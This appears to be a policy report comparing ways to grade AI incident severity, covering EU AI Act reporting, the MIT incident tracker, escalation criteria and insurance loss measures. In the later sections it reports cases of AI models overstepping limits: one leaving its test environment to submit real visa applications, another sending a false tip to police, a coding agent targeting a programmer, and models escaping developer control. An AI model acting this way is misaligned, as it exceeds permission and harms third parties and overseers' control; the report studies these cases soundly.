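The agent can now empty a bank account, but its use-based tier has not changed. If an employer had used the original chatbot to rank job applicants, the chatbot would have become high-risk even without tools. The employer or software firm that gave it this purpose could then become its legal provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the original company would have to supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and provide technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

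Connecting tools to a finished model requires no training computation, so the automatic presumption of systemic risk doesn't take it into account. Extra training in how to use the tools, however, might push a model from 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations to 1.1 × 10²⁵, and systemic risk would then be presumed even if the model had hardly improved. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, and an annex to the Act lists "the tools it has access to" among the factors it may consider. Affordances therefore matter under this part of the Act only when the Commission chooses to consider them.

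Only the Code directly addresses the new tools. It lists "access to additional tools" as a reason for a company to update its report on why a model's risks are acceptable. For a deliberate change like this one, the company must finish the new assessment before customers get the agent, and its tests must match the tool access it expects in real use. The wording on tiers doesn't mention affordances. But they affect the test results, and a company could perhaps count them among its "other suitable metrics", so the tier may rise before anyone loses money.

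The definition of a serious incident doesn't change either, which seems to be an advantage here. If a patient ended up in hospital after receiving the wrong dose of a medicine, the harm would be indirect if the chatbot had recommended the dose and more direct if the agent had ordered it, but the category would be the same. The definition works less well for financial losses. An agent that pays €5 million to a fraudster has presumably caused serious harm to property in the ordinary sense. But the tests in the draft guidance are whether the owner can still use the property for its intended purpose and how the damage compares with its purchase price, and neither makes sense for a bank balance.

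### How reports show severity

The Code doesn't require companies to give an incident a severity score. Their initial report must cover the resulting harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the response. The level of detail must suit the severity, but the Code includes no method for judging that. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, based on the same list.

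The nearest thing to a ranking is the set of deadlines, which run from when the company learns of its model's involvement.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

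The Act itself links reporting time to severity for high-risk systems, in a provision reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). But these deadlines would make a poor severity scale. A company has ten days to report a death but five to report a break-in that hurt nobody, and an incident that put 500 people in hospital would fall into the category with the longest deadline. The deadlines make more sense as a measure of urgency, because the authorities can still limit the damage from a failing power grid or an attacker inside a network.

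The Code also lets a company combine similar incidents within the reporting period into one report. This reduces paperwork, but anyone who measures harm by counting reports will underestimate it.

The Code sets a separate reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition doesn't mention them. A breach may lead to one of the listed harms, for example by exposing personal data in violation of people's rights, but not every breach does. The Code can't add to the Act's requirements, so a company that follows the Code might report a breach that caused none of these harms, even though the law doesn't require it to.

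This gap may help explain why lawyers and commentators disagree about real cases. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face intrusion, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the intrusion reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about a separate security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The article also says the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported.

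### The argument over technology-neutral law

Lawyers call a rule technology-neutral if it regulates an effect or an activity without naming the technology. Examples include a harm threshold and a ban on fraud that applies to letters, telephones and AI agents alike. Bert-Jaap Koops's *Should ICT Regulation be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) sets out the main reasons for neutrality, which are that neutral rules can last longer and avoid favouring one technology over another that does the same thing. Neutral rules also tend to be vaguer, which makes it harder for people to know in advance what the law requires.

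Critics reply that neutral wording still carries assumptions about the technology its drafters knew. American copyright law, for example, gives owners control over transmitting a performance to the public "by means of any device or process". Aereo gave each subscriber a separate tiny antenna and a separate recording of television broadcasts, and argued that it was making thousands of private transmissions. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014, but three of the nine justices dissented. The wording covered any device, but it most easily fitted a broadcaster that sends one signal to many people.

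The AI Act contains similar assumptions. The term "intended purpose" doesn't name a technology, but it assumes that each product has a purpose. The rules for general-purpose models mostly begin to apply when a company places a model on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that lawmakers had a static, finished model in mind, so an unreleased model that escapes during testing may fall outside the rules.

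Recital 115, an explanatory passage reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, partly addresses this by calling for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. The Code also covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But a recital can't override the Act's definitions and the Code is voluntary, so the gap seems real for a company that has never sold the model.

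The objection also applies to units of harm, though with less force. A death counts the same whatever technology caused it. "Harm to property" is more vulnerable to the objection, at least as the Commission's draft interprets it, because the purchase-price test assumes physical objects that somebody bought. A better test, such as the cost of restoring the victim's position, could fix this without mentioning AI.

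Another response is to write specific rules and revise them often. Paul Ohm made this case for American surveillance law in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), partly because specific rules force legislators to reconsider when the technology changes. The EU does some of both. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure without a new law. It can also update a list of AI technologies, added in 2026, that shows which kinds of system each certification body is qualified to assess. Agentic AI is on that list, under emerging technologies that no other code covers. The Commission can't amend the definition of a serious incident this way, so if agents cause a kind of harm that the definition leaves out, the Parliament and member governments would have to change the Act.

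## The MIT incident severity scale and a test of what harm scales miss

The EU's definition of a serious incident has only one level, so it doesn't distinguish one death from a thousand. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), grades harm on five levels, none of them defined by capabilities. It is probably the closest existing example of an AI severity scale based on harm alone.

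The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Its *Harm Taxonomy* gives every incident a level from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each of 13 categories. Ten of these come from CSET, the Georgetown research centre: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The tracker adds psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which roughly means damage to people's ability to find out what is true. The levels are not combined into a single score, so an incident can be rated severe for privacy and negligible for property.

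### From CSET's categories to levels

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out the CSET categories and a test for which events belong in them. They count an event as an AI harm only if it would not have happened without the AI's behaviour. The 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian qualifies, because the car's software was slow to recognise the pedestrian. The test excludes a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff hadn't applied its brakes after maintenance.

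An investigator can apply this scope condition by working out what caused the harm, without measuring how capable the system was. But Hoffmann and Frase leave each user of the framework to decide what counts as AI. A study limited to generative AI would exclude the Uber collision, although that wouldn't make the death any less severe.

They also left severity for later work. CSET had already tried grading it in the AI Incident Database, on a scale from negligible to critical. Harm was severe if a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", and critical if many were. The Uber collision would therefore count as severe.

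Hoffmann and Frase describe a self-driving car that runs a red light because it can't detect the signal when the sun is at a certain angle. The car might hit a pedestrian, miss one who jumps clear at the last second, or cross an empty junction. It is equally capable in all three cases. Because of the words "or were almost", CSET's earlier levels would give the collision and the narrow escape the same grade, which mixes realised with potential severity. The MIT tracker grades the harm that an incident caused, so the narrow escape would presumably be negligible.

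### What the levels mean

The tracker's makers wanted countable criteria wherever possible. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the tracker, used five levels and the original ten categories in the survey of 272 experts. The survey's top level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The lowest level for physical harm runs from no injury to minor injuries.

That leaves three levels for everything between a serious injury and 999,999 deaths, so at least one must span a hundredfold range or more. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019, which Hoffmann and Frase cite as harm involving an algorithmic system, killed 346 people. They would reach the top level of CSET's earlier scale, but the top level of the survey's scale requires nearly 3,000 times as many deaths. The survey's scale leaves much more room for future disasters, but it puts very different accidents on the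 same level.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, scored a real event using MIT's categories. Security researchers found an unprotected database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and got into it in under three minutes. It held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, which work like passwords for software. Gomez and colleagues rated the realised severity at 2 to 3, and the potential severity at 4 to 5 if somebody had exploited the tokens.

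The higher score depends on what the tokens would have let a thief do, which is a judgement about affordances more than about how clever any model is.

### No exchange rate between categories

Mylius (2025), who developed the tool, writes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that its makers don't claim levels are equivalent across categories. A level 4 for privacy is worse than a level 3 for privacy, but it isn't necessarily as bad as a level 4 for physical harm. This is sensible, because equating levels across categories would require deciding, for example, how many leaked medical records are as bad as a death.

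It is difficult in practice to avoid comparing severity across categories. Gomez and colleagues treat level 4 in any category as severe enough to help trigger an international response, so for that decision a level 4 for privacy is equivalent to a level 4 for physical harm. They acknowledge that their framework involves "implicit commensuration", meaning that it compares different kinds of harm without stating how much of one is equivalent to how much of another. Anyone who uses a single cut-off for all 13 categories makes the same kind of comparison.

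The scale also leaves out diffuse harms, which build up across many events. The tracker's example is labour displacement. If thousands of companies each stop hiring a few translators, there may be no incident to report, even if most translators end up earning much less. The scale misses these harms because it grades incidents one at a time, which has nothing to do with capabilities.

### How a language model assigns the levels

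The tracker covers far too many incidents for a person to grade them all. Giudici and colleagues analysed a version of its data with 1,498 incidents, each rated for direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of the ten original categories. That makes 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in total.

The tracker therefore uses a language model. In April 2025, according to Mylius, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first read the reports about an incident, summarised them and listed the harms in each category. It then rated the severity of those harms from the list alone. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to mistakes. The model also wrote a short justification for each decision so that people could see why a rating was wrong.

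When the tracker used a scale from 0 to 10, spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents were rated one or two points away from a human's severity rating, and a few were much further off. In June, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) switched to a scale from 1 to 5, partly to remove ambiguities. The 20% figure is a poor guide to the current ratings because a two-point error matters much more on the newer scale, where it is the difference between minor and severe.

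The tracker's makers now report that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but they haven't yet published the study behind this. TIME described the approach as not fully validated, and the makers themselves advise treating trends in the data as indicative.

How reassuring this is depends on how well the humans agree with each other. CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case they reviewed, a Scottish football club's AI camera missed the play because it kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, and others would say it caused the referee or the fans emotional distress. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the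 same incident different severity ratings because the reports are incomplete.

Simple percentages can also make agreement look better than it is, because most incidents do no harm in most categories. Suppose two raters each call 90% of incidents negligible for property damage and 10% something higher. If they assigned these labels at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers correct for this with the kappa statistic, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For raters who agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

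*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses kappa to check a different language-model tool on two topics, injuries from autonomous vehicles and incidents involving chatbots. It compares agreement between pairs of humans with agreement between the model and each human. Each topic had only three to six pairs of humans, too few to establish that the model does as well as people. In one test, one human agreed perfectly with the model, possibly because the model's answers had leaked to that rater.

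None of these checks required knowing what the AI systems in the incidents could do. The assignment rule uses descriptions of harm, and its weakness is that people disagree about harms they can't count.

### The OECD's steps from incident to disaster

The OECD's definitions have fewer levels than the MIT scale, but they also cover potential harm. Perset and Aranda define three levels of realised harm. An AI incident can involve any injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition of a serious incident, which closely follows the EU's wording, requires a death or a serious form of one of these harms. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

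The scale has only two levels for potential harm, hazards and serious hazards. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, so a model that might kill one person and a model that might shut down a country's hospitals are both serious hazards. Having only two levels may be realistic, since it is hard to establish that an event could have killed someone, and harder to establish how many people it could have killed.

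Perset and Aranda's definition of a disaster doesn't mention what the AI can do, but it does depend on how well the victims can cope. Forty poisoned people might overwhelm the only clinic on a small island but be manageable for a large city's hospitals. A casualty count would treat the two events as equal. Their definition is better than that count for deciding who needs outside help, but worse for comparing AI systems, because the same failure ranks higher in a poorer place.

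They let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means and don't explain which small incidents to group when several add up to a serious one. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, needed a rule for this because it combined three databases. It treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as an incident, and keeps separate occurrences of the same kind apart. When in doubt, it leaves records unmerged, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate, while a wrong merge "erases an incident". This rule works well for counting incidents but poorly for noticing that many small harms have the same source.

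### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules for escalating AI incidents identify the incidents that should be escalated. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination, then applied them to ten cases.

The first two criteria are whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident is outside the rules' scope, as military uses often are. The third is a short list of events that trigger escalation immediately. The fourth groups incidents with a common cause. The fifth is whether harm in any MIT category has reached level 4. The remaining criteria cover spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. The result can be escalation, an alert to other governments, or no international action.

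They chose these criteria from 27 candidates. They rejected the novelty of the incident, the environment in which the system was operating, and the system's level of autonomy, which is close to capability, among others. They thought that autonomy did not justify escalation by itself and that the immediate triggers already covered the cases that mattered.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
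| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Thousands of people used Grok to make sexual deepfakes | Escalate | Grouping, then severity |
| Moltbook left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Grouping, then severity |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
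| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated news | Escalate | Grouping, spread and irreversibility |
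| A Russian network filled websites with propaganda for AI models to train on | Escalate | Grouping, spread and irreversibility |

Gomez and colleagues excluded the school shooting and ricin cases because of scope conditions, before anyone applied the severity scale. They didn't discard any case for being too mild. A school shooting is plainly severe, and so is a ricin attack if it happens.

The people who wrote the criteria also chose the incidents and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. The test is therefore better evidence of where such rules can go wrong than of how often they do.

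### Why mass deepfakes stopped at level 3

At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, some of minors. OpenAI reported that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week, or 0.07%, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. When Gomez and colleagues applied the MIT scale's written descriptions to these cases, neither scored above level 3 in any category.

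One reason was that the descriptions had no good place for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. The tracker's newer categories, for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation, should help with these cases, but somebody had to notice the gap before adding them. A list of harms can be incomplete in the same way as a list of dangerous capabilities, although new kinds of harm probably appear less often than new capabilities.

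The other reason was that the harm was spread across categories. Both cases scored 3 in several, and the scale has no rule for combining scores. Adding more categories wouldn't solve this and could make it worse by dividing the same harm into smaller pieces. A rule that three 3s make a 4 would solve it, but it would require assuming that a 3 for privacy is comparable to a 3 for civil rights, which the scale's makers decline to claim.

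### What grouping changed

Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single deepfake might score 2 or 3, while millions together would score 4 or 5. Grouping incidents also helped with assessing cause, since nobody can tell whether one chatbot conversation made a person ill, but a pattern across many users is easier to assess.

However, their account of the severity score is hard to follow. They report that both cases led to escalation because of severity, which requires level 4, but also that neither reached level 4 in any category. They seem to have judged each group severe as a whole, even though no single category's wording supported it. If so, the result depended not only on grouping but also on judgement that the scale doesn't describe.

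Capability also enters through the grouping rule, which groups incidents that share a technical, capability or contextual cause within a set period. The people making deepfakes were not working together, so Grok's ability to produce the images connected them. The harm is still to the people pictured, but how many of them count towards one event may depend on a capability. A regulator could avoid this by grouping all of one product's incidents in a month, but that would miss the same abuse spread thinly across ten rival products.

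Even grouping works badly for harms that never stop, such as the steady psychological harm from chatbots. If rules treat such a harm as a permanent emergency, escalation loses its meaning. Gomez and colleagues would borrow a method from banks, which monitor fraud losses and respond when they exceed a set tolerance. Suppose 0.07% of a chatbot's 700 million weekly users (490,000 people) normally show signs of crisis, and the tolerance is 0.09% (630,000 people). The company would have to report once the number exceeded 630,000.

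This rule doesn't refer to capabilities. But it treats the initial level of harm as normal, so a product that has hurt people at a constant rate since launch would never exceed the rule's tolerance. The rule also needs definitions that companies share. OpenAI counts users with risk factors for certain conditions, while Anthropic has measured how often conversations with Claude could leave people disempowered, and nobody can add the two measures together.

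### Triggers that come before harm

The immediate triggers are assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. Gomez and colleagues would escalate these before anyone is hurt if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. For instance, a developer may find that its model helped somebody with a pathogen but have no way of learning what that person did next.

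Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. One case has harmed only one person, but countries report it because of what the virus can do.

The AI triggers are also events, but an assessor can recognise only some of them without judging capability. Stolen weights leave traces in access records, and a company can often establish from its logs that a model has escaped its control. For weapons assistance, someone has to decide whether the model's answer would have helped. A correct but vague paragraph about toxins may be no more useful than a library book. An expert who decides this is assessing the model's capability, even if only as shown in one conversation.

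The choice of triggers also depends on capability. Theft of model weights makes sense as a trigger only if the model is dangerous, since stealing a weak model's weights would be an ordinary crime. A regulator could limit the trigger to models above some capability threshold, or keep the rule simpler and accept some unimportant reports.

Two of the ten cases show how much the scale still depends on interpretation. The espionage campaign set off an immediate trigger, although people directed it and spying isn't obviously on the list. The alleged ricin plot didn't, because AI's involvement must be established first and investigators hadn't confirmed it. The suspect already knew some toxicology. A trigger meant to work before harm occurs can be too slow if someone must first prove that AI played a part.

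### Severity in the US federal practices

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary advice on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

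The agencies don't grade severity. They write that it may vary with the agent's actions and the degree of impact on internal or external systems, and they list severity scores as a subject for future work. In the meantime, they advise each organisation to set up its own scoring, so two companies could give the same event different levels. The word "significant" also requires a judgement about severity before an event counts as an incident.

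*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) discusses a case that fits the definition well. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

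This incident would probably rate as negligible in every category of the MIT scale. A score based on the agent's actions might be much higher, because the model left its test environment and dealt with a real government office without permission. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The harm from a false tip depends largely on what officers do with it, and Anthropic didn't detect this one until late September.

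## Insurance: money as the common unit, and disputes over what counts as one event

Insurers avoid the difficulty of comparing the MIT scale's 13 categories by measuring every harm they cover in money. This lets them add up claims for a burnt warehouse, a crushed hand and a week without computers. They can price these losses without knowing what an AI system can do, but they have still spent years in court over which losses count and which ones are part of the same event.

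### Four ways to state a loss

Economic loss is the total cost of an event to everyone it affects. Insured loss is the part insurers must pay, after deductibles (the first part of each loss, which the customer bears) and limits (the most the insurer will pay). Severity scales based on these two measures can rank events in opposite orders. In 2025, hackers cost the British retailer Marks & Spencer far less than they cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. But Marks & Spencer recorded £100 million of insurance income in its half-year results, while Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance at the time.

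Two other measures describe possible future losses. An exceedance probability is the chance that a year's losses will be at least a given size. A probable maximum loss is the size of loss that corresponds to a chosen probability, such as 1 in 100 per year.

Here is a made-up insurer whose customers all depend on the same cloud provider.

| Worst outage in the year | Chance | Insured loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
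|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | $0 | 100% |
| Hours | 10% | $10 million | 12.5% |
| Days | 2% | $100 million | 2.5% |
| Weeks | 0.5% | $1 billion | 0.5% |

The expected loss is $8 million a year ($1 million + $2 million + $5 million). The 1-in-100 probable maximum loss is $100 million, because the chance of losing at least that much is above 1% and the chance of a $1 billion loss is below 1%. The 1-in-200 figure is $1 billion. A probable maximum loss quoted without its probability could therefore be off by a factor of ten here. The last column is more informative than either figure because it shows severity and likelihood separately, much like the limits on accident frequency that GovAI describes in other industries.

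### What money leaves out

Insured loss includes only damage that a policy covers and someone claims for. If a flood destroys two identical houses and only one owner has insurance, the insured loss counts one house. Economic loss includes both, but it values property at its price, so damage to a rich family's holiday home can count for more than the loss of everything a poor family owned.

Violations of rights are even harder to measure in money. A biased recruitment system might reject 10,000 people who never learn why and so are unlikely to sue. If a few do, the insurer records the harm as the amount of the court award or settlement. Damage to public trust in an election has no claimant. Insurers do pay for deaths, but the amounts depend largely on the victim's earnings and the cover somebody bought, so they are a poor guide to what a life is worth in money.

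### The Cyber Monitoring Centre's five categories

The British insurance industry set up the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit, to rate the severity of cyber events after they happen. It began work in February 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* explains that the centre's scale combines the total financial loss with the number of organisations that each lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations. A committee of experts reviews the evidence and chooses a category from 1 to 5.

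The scale starts at losses of £100 million, according to *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre* by Lewis (2025), who helped set up the centre. Category 3 requires a loss of £1 billion to £5 billion and more than 2,700 affected organisations. Category 5 requires a loss of more than £5 billion and more than 136,000 affected organisations, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). Category 5 has no upper limit, so losses of £6 billion and £600 billion would both be rated 5, but readers could still tell them apart because the centre also publishes its estimate in pounds.

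In spring 2025, hackers disrupted M&S and another retailer, the Co-op. The Cyber Monitoring Centre rated the disruption as Category 2, with a likely cost of £270 million to £440 million, according to Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a 'Category 2 cyber hurricane', say UK experts*. In late August, an attack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The centre rated it as Category 3, estimating a UK loss of £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) across more than 5,000 organisations, and believes it was the most economically damaging cyber event the UK has had (Cyber Monitoring Centre, 2025).

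In the centre's £1.9 billion estimate, each week without production cost the company's UK manufacturing operations £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs, or £540 million over five weeks. The centre then assumed a steady recovery from 8 October until early January, which at the same weekly rate would add very roughly £700 million, before subtracting any lost production made up later. Most of the remainder is presumably suppliers' losses. The centre published the estimate on 22 October, so much of this "realised" loss was still a forecast.

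It was a forecast of car production, though, and didn't require knowing what the attackers were able to do. The centre remarked that unusually few technical details of the attack had come out, but it wanted them mainly to find out whether the attack had damaged the systems that run factory machinery, which would have raised the repair bill. The scale can also rate events that involve no attacker. In a 2024 trial, the centre also gave Category 3 to the failure of a CrowdStrike security update that crashed computers around the world, according to Computer Weekly.

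The scale leaves out legal liability, fines, apology payments and effects on individuals, as we'd expect of a scale based on money. The centre excludes these costs because they aren't known soon after an event and many of them only move money from one party to another. It does count extortion payments, although a ransom moves money too. The same trial put the 2023 attack on the file-transfer service MOVEit in Category 2, even though the attack exposed the personal data of about 64 million people.

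The 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, is the most awkward case. Trend Micro reports that at least two patients suffered long-term or permanent harm to their health. The centre had classed the attack as mid-level, but Ciaran Martin, who chairs its committee, said he would still describe it in a speech as one of the most serious recent attacks on the UK, because its effects on people went beyond its financial impact.

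The British government's National Cyber Security Centre publishes a separate scale, on which the worst events are Category 1 instead of Category 5. An attack is in Category 1 if it causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, and also leads to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. This covers more kinds of harm than a sum of money does, but it depends on words such as "severe" and has no numbers to settle a disagreement.

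### Whether two attacks are one event

The Cyber Monitoring Centre counted the cyberattacks on M&S and Co-op as one event because one group had probably carried out both, the companies disclosed them at about the same time, and the methods were similar, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*. It left out a similar attack on Harrods because it knew too little about the cause and effects.

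Counting the M&S and Co-op attacks as one event affects the ratings. CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* notes that M&S probably accounts for most of the loss. If the Co-op's share was a quarter, it lost about £68 million at the low end of the estimate, which would be too small for the scale by itself. The centre uses attackers' identity and methods to decide what counts as one event, but it doesn't need to know how skilled they are.

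Far more money depended on the same question after 11 September 2001. Larry Silverstein's companies had leased the World Trade Center that July and insured it with about two dozen insurers for a total of about $3.55 billion per "occurrence". Two hijacked planes hit the two towers about 17 minutes apart. The insurers could owe at most about $3.55 billion if that was one occurrence, or about $7.1 billion if it was two.

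Most of the insurers hadn't yet issued final policies, so the courts first had to decide which wording each had agreed to. One form defined an occurrence as all losses from one cause or "one series of similar causes". In 2003 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the attack was plainly a single occurrence under that definition for three insurers. Another insurer's form didn't define the word, so the court left its meaning to a jury. In December 2004 a jury found that there had been two occurrences for nine insurers, which raised the most they could owe from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. The most that all the insurers together could owe was then roughly $4.6 billion.

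The same attack was therefore one event for some insurers and two for others. The definition of an event had failed, but the unit and the scope condition worked well enough, since both sides counted losses in dollars and agreed that the policies covered the destruction. A better account of the hijackers' capabilities wouldn't have settled the dispute, because everyone knew there had been one plot and two planes. California's SB 53 could lead to a similar dispute because it leaves "single incident" undefined.

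Reinsurers, who insure insurers, often avoid these disputes over storms by treating all the damage within a fixed period, such as 72 hours, as one event. The length of the period is arbitrary, but both sides know it in advance. A fixed period would work less well for a software fault that goes unnoticed for months.

### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck lost the use of more than 40,000 computers and put its losses at about $1.4 billion.

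Merck claimed on its property insurance, which covered "all risks" apart from listed exclusions and included damage to data and software. But insurers had mostly priced property cover for fires, storms and broken machinery. Many other property policies didn't mention computer attacks, so insurers had taken on a risk without charging for it. They came to call this "silent" cyber cover.

Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey judge ruled against them in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023, with about $700 million still in dispute. The appeals court held that the exclusion required some military action, so it didn't apply to an attack on a company that supplied accounting software to ordinary businesses, whoever was behind it. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's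 highest court heard the case.

The scope condition failed here. The dispute was over whether wording meant for tanks and bombers also applied to a computer program. Merck could put its loss in dollars, and nobody had to decide whether NotPetya was one event or several. As critics of technology-neutral law would expect, the phrase "hostile or warlike action" reflected assumptions about how governments attack.

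Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, responded by changing the scope condition. It told underwriters to make clear whether each policy covered cyber losses. From March 2023, it also required standalone cyber policies to exclude at least state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security. To apply this exclusion, insurers have to establish who was responsible and how severe the effects were. They don't have to assess how advanced the attack was, although proving a government was behind it may be harder than judging its sophistication.

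### What insurers now exclude, and what they sell

Insurers seem keen not to repeat this with AI. AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked American regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, the Financial Times reported, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Its definition of generative AI covers systems that are trained on data and can create content such as text, images or code.

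That definition makes the scope of cover depend on a capability. If a hardware shop gave a customer dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products, the customer could end up in hospital. Under the exclusion, the shop might be covered if the advice came from a printed leaflet but not if it came from a chatbot, even though the injury and the bill would be the same. Berkley's wording is broader and applies to almost any use of AI, which would leave less room for dispute about what a system can do but more about what caused the loss. For example, if an AI system recommends a payment and a tired clerk approves it, somebody has to decide whether the loss arose from AI.

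Some companies now sell the AI cover that other insurers are withdrawing. An Institute for Law & AI post, written by someone who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), lists AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among the start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk. In 2025, Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Losses from a chatbot whose answers fell from 95% correct to 85% could qualify, but the same losses from one that had been 85% correct from the start presumably wouldn't. The insurer measures the loss in money but uses a measure of the tool's ability to decide whether the policy applies.

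The companies that build the largest models have had trouble buying enough insurance. Econofact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI couldn't get enough to cover its potential litigation costs. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders its insurance may be insufficient for the scale of harm an AI incident could cause. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a stronger insurance market.

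### One model failing for thousands of customers

Insurers' biggest fear about AI seems to be that many customers will suffer losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of losses.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because an AI agent makes a mistake. Its expected loss is $100 million a year. If the mistakes are independent, the total will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million, and the insurer can charge each customer a little over $10,000. If all 10,000 instead use the same model, and it fails for everyone or for no one, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It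 would need far more capital to survive a year like that.

Real customers fall somewhere between these extremes. To estimate where, the insurer needs to know who uses which model, how quickly the developer can withdraw a faulty version, and how many customers could manage without it. These are mostly facts about exposure rather than capability. Affordances matter too, because a bad update to a model that only drafts emails will cost much less than the same update to an agent that can delete customer records.

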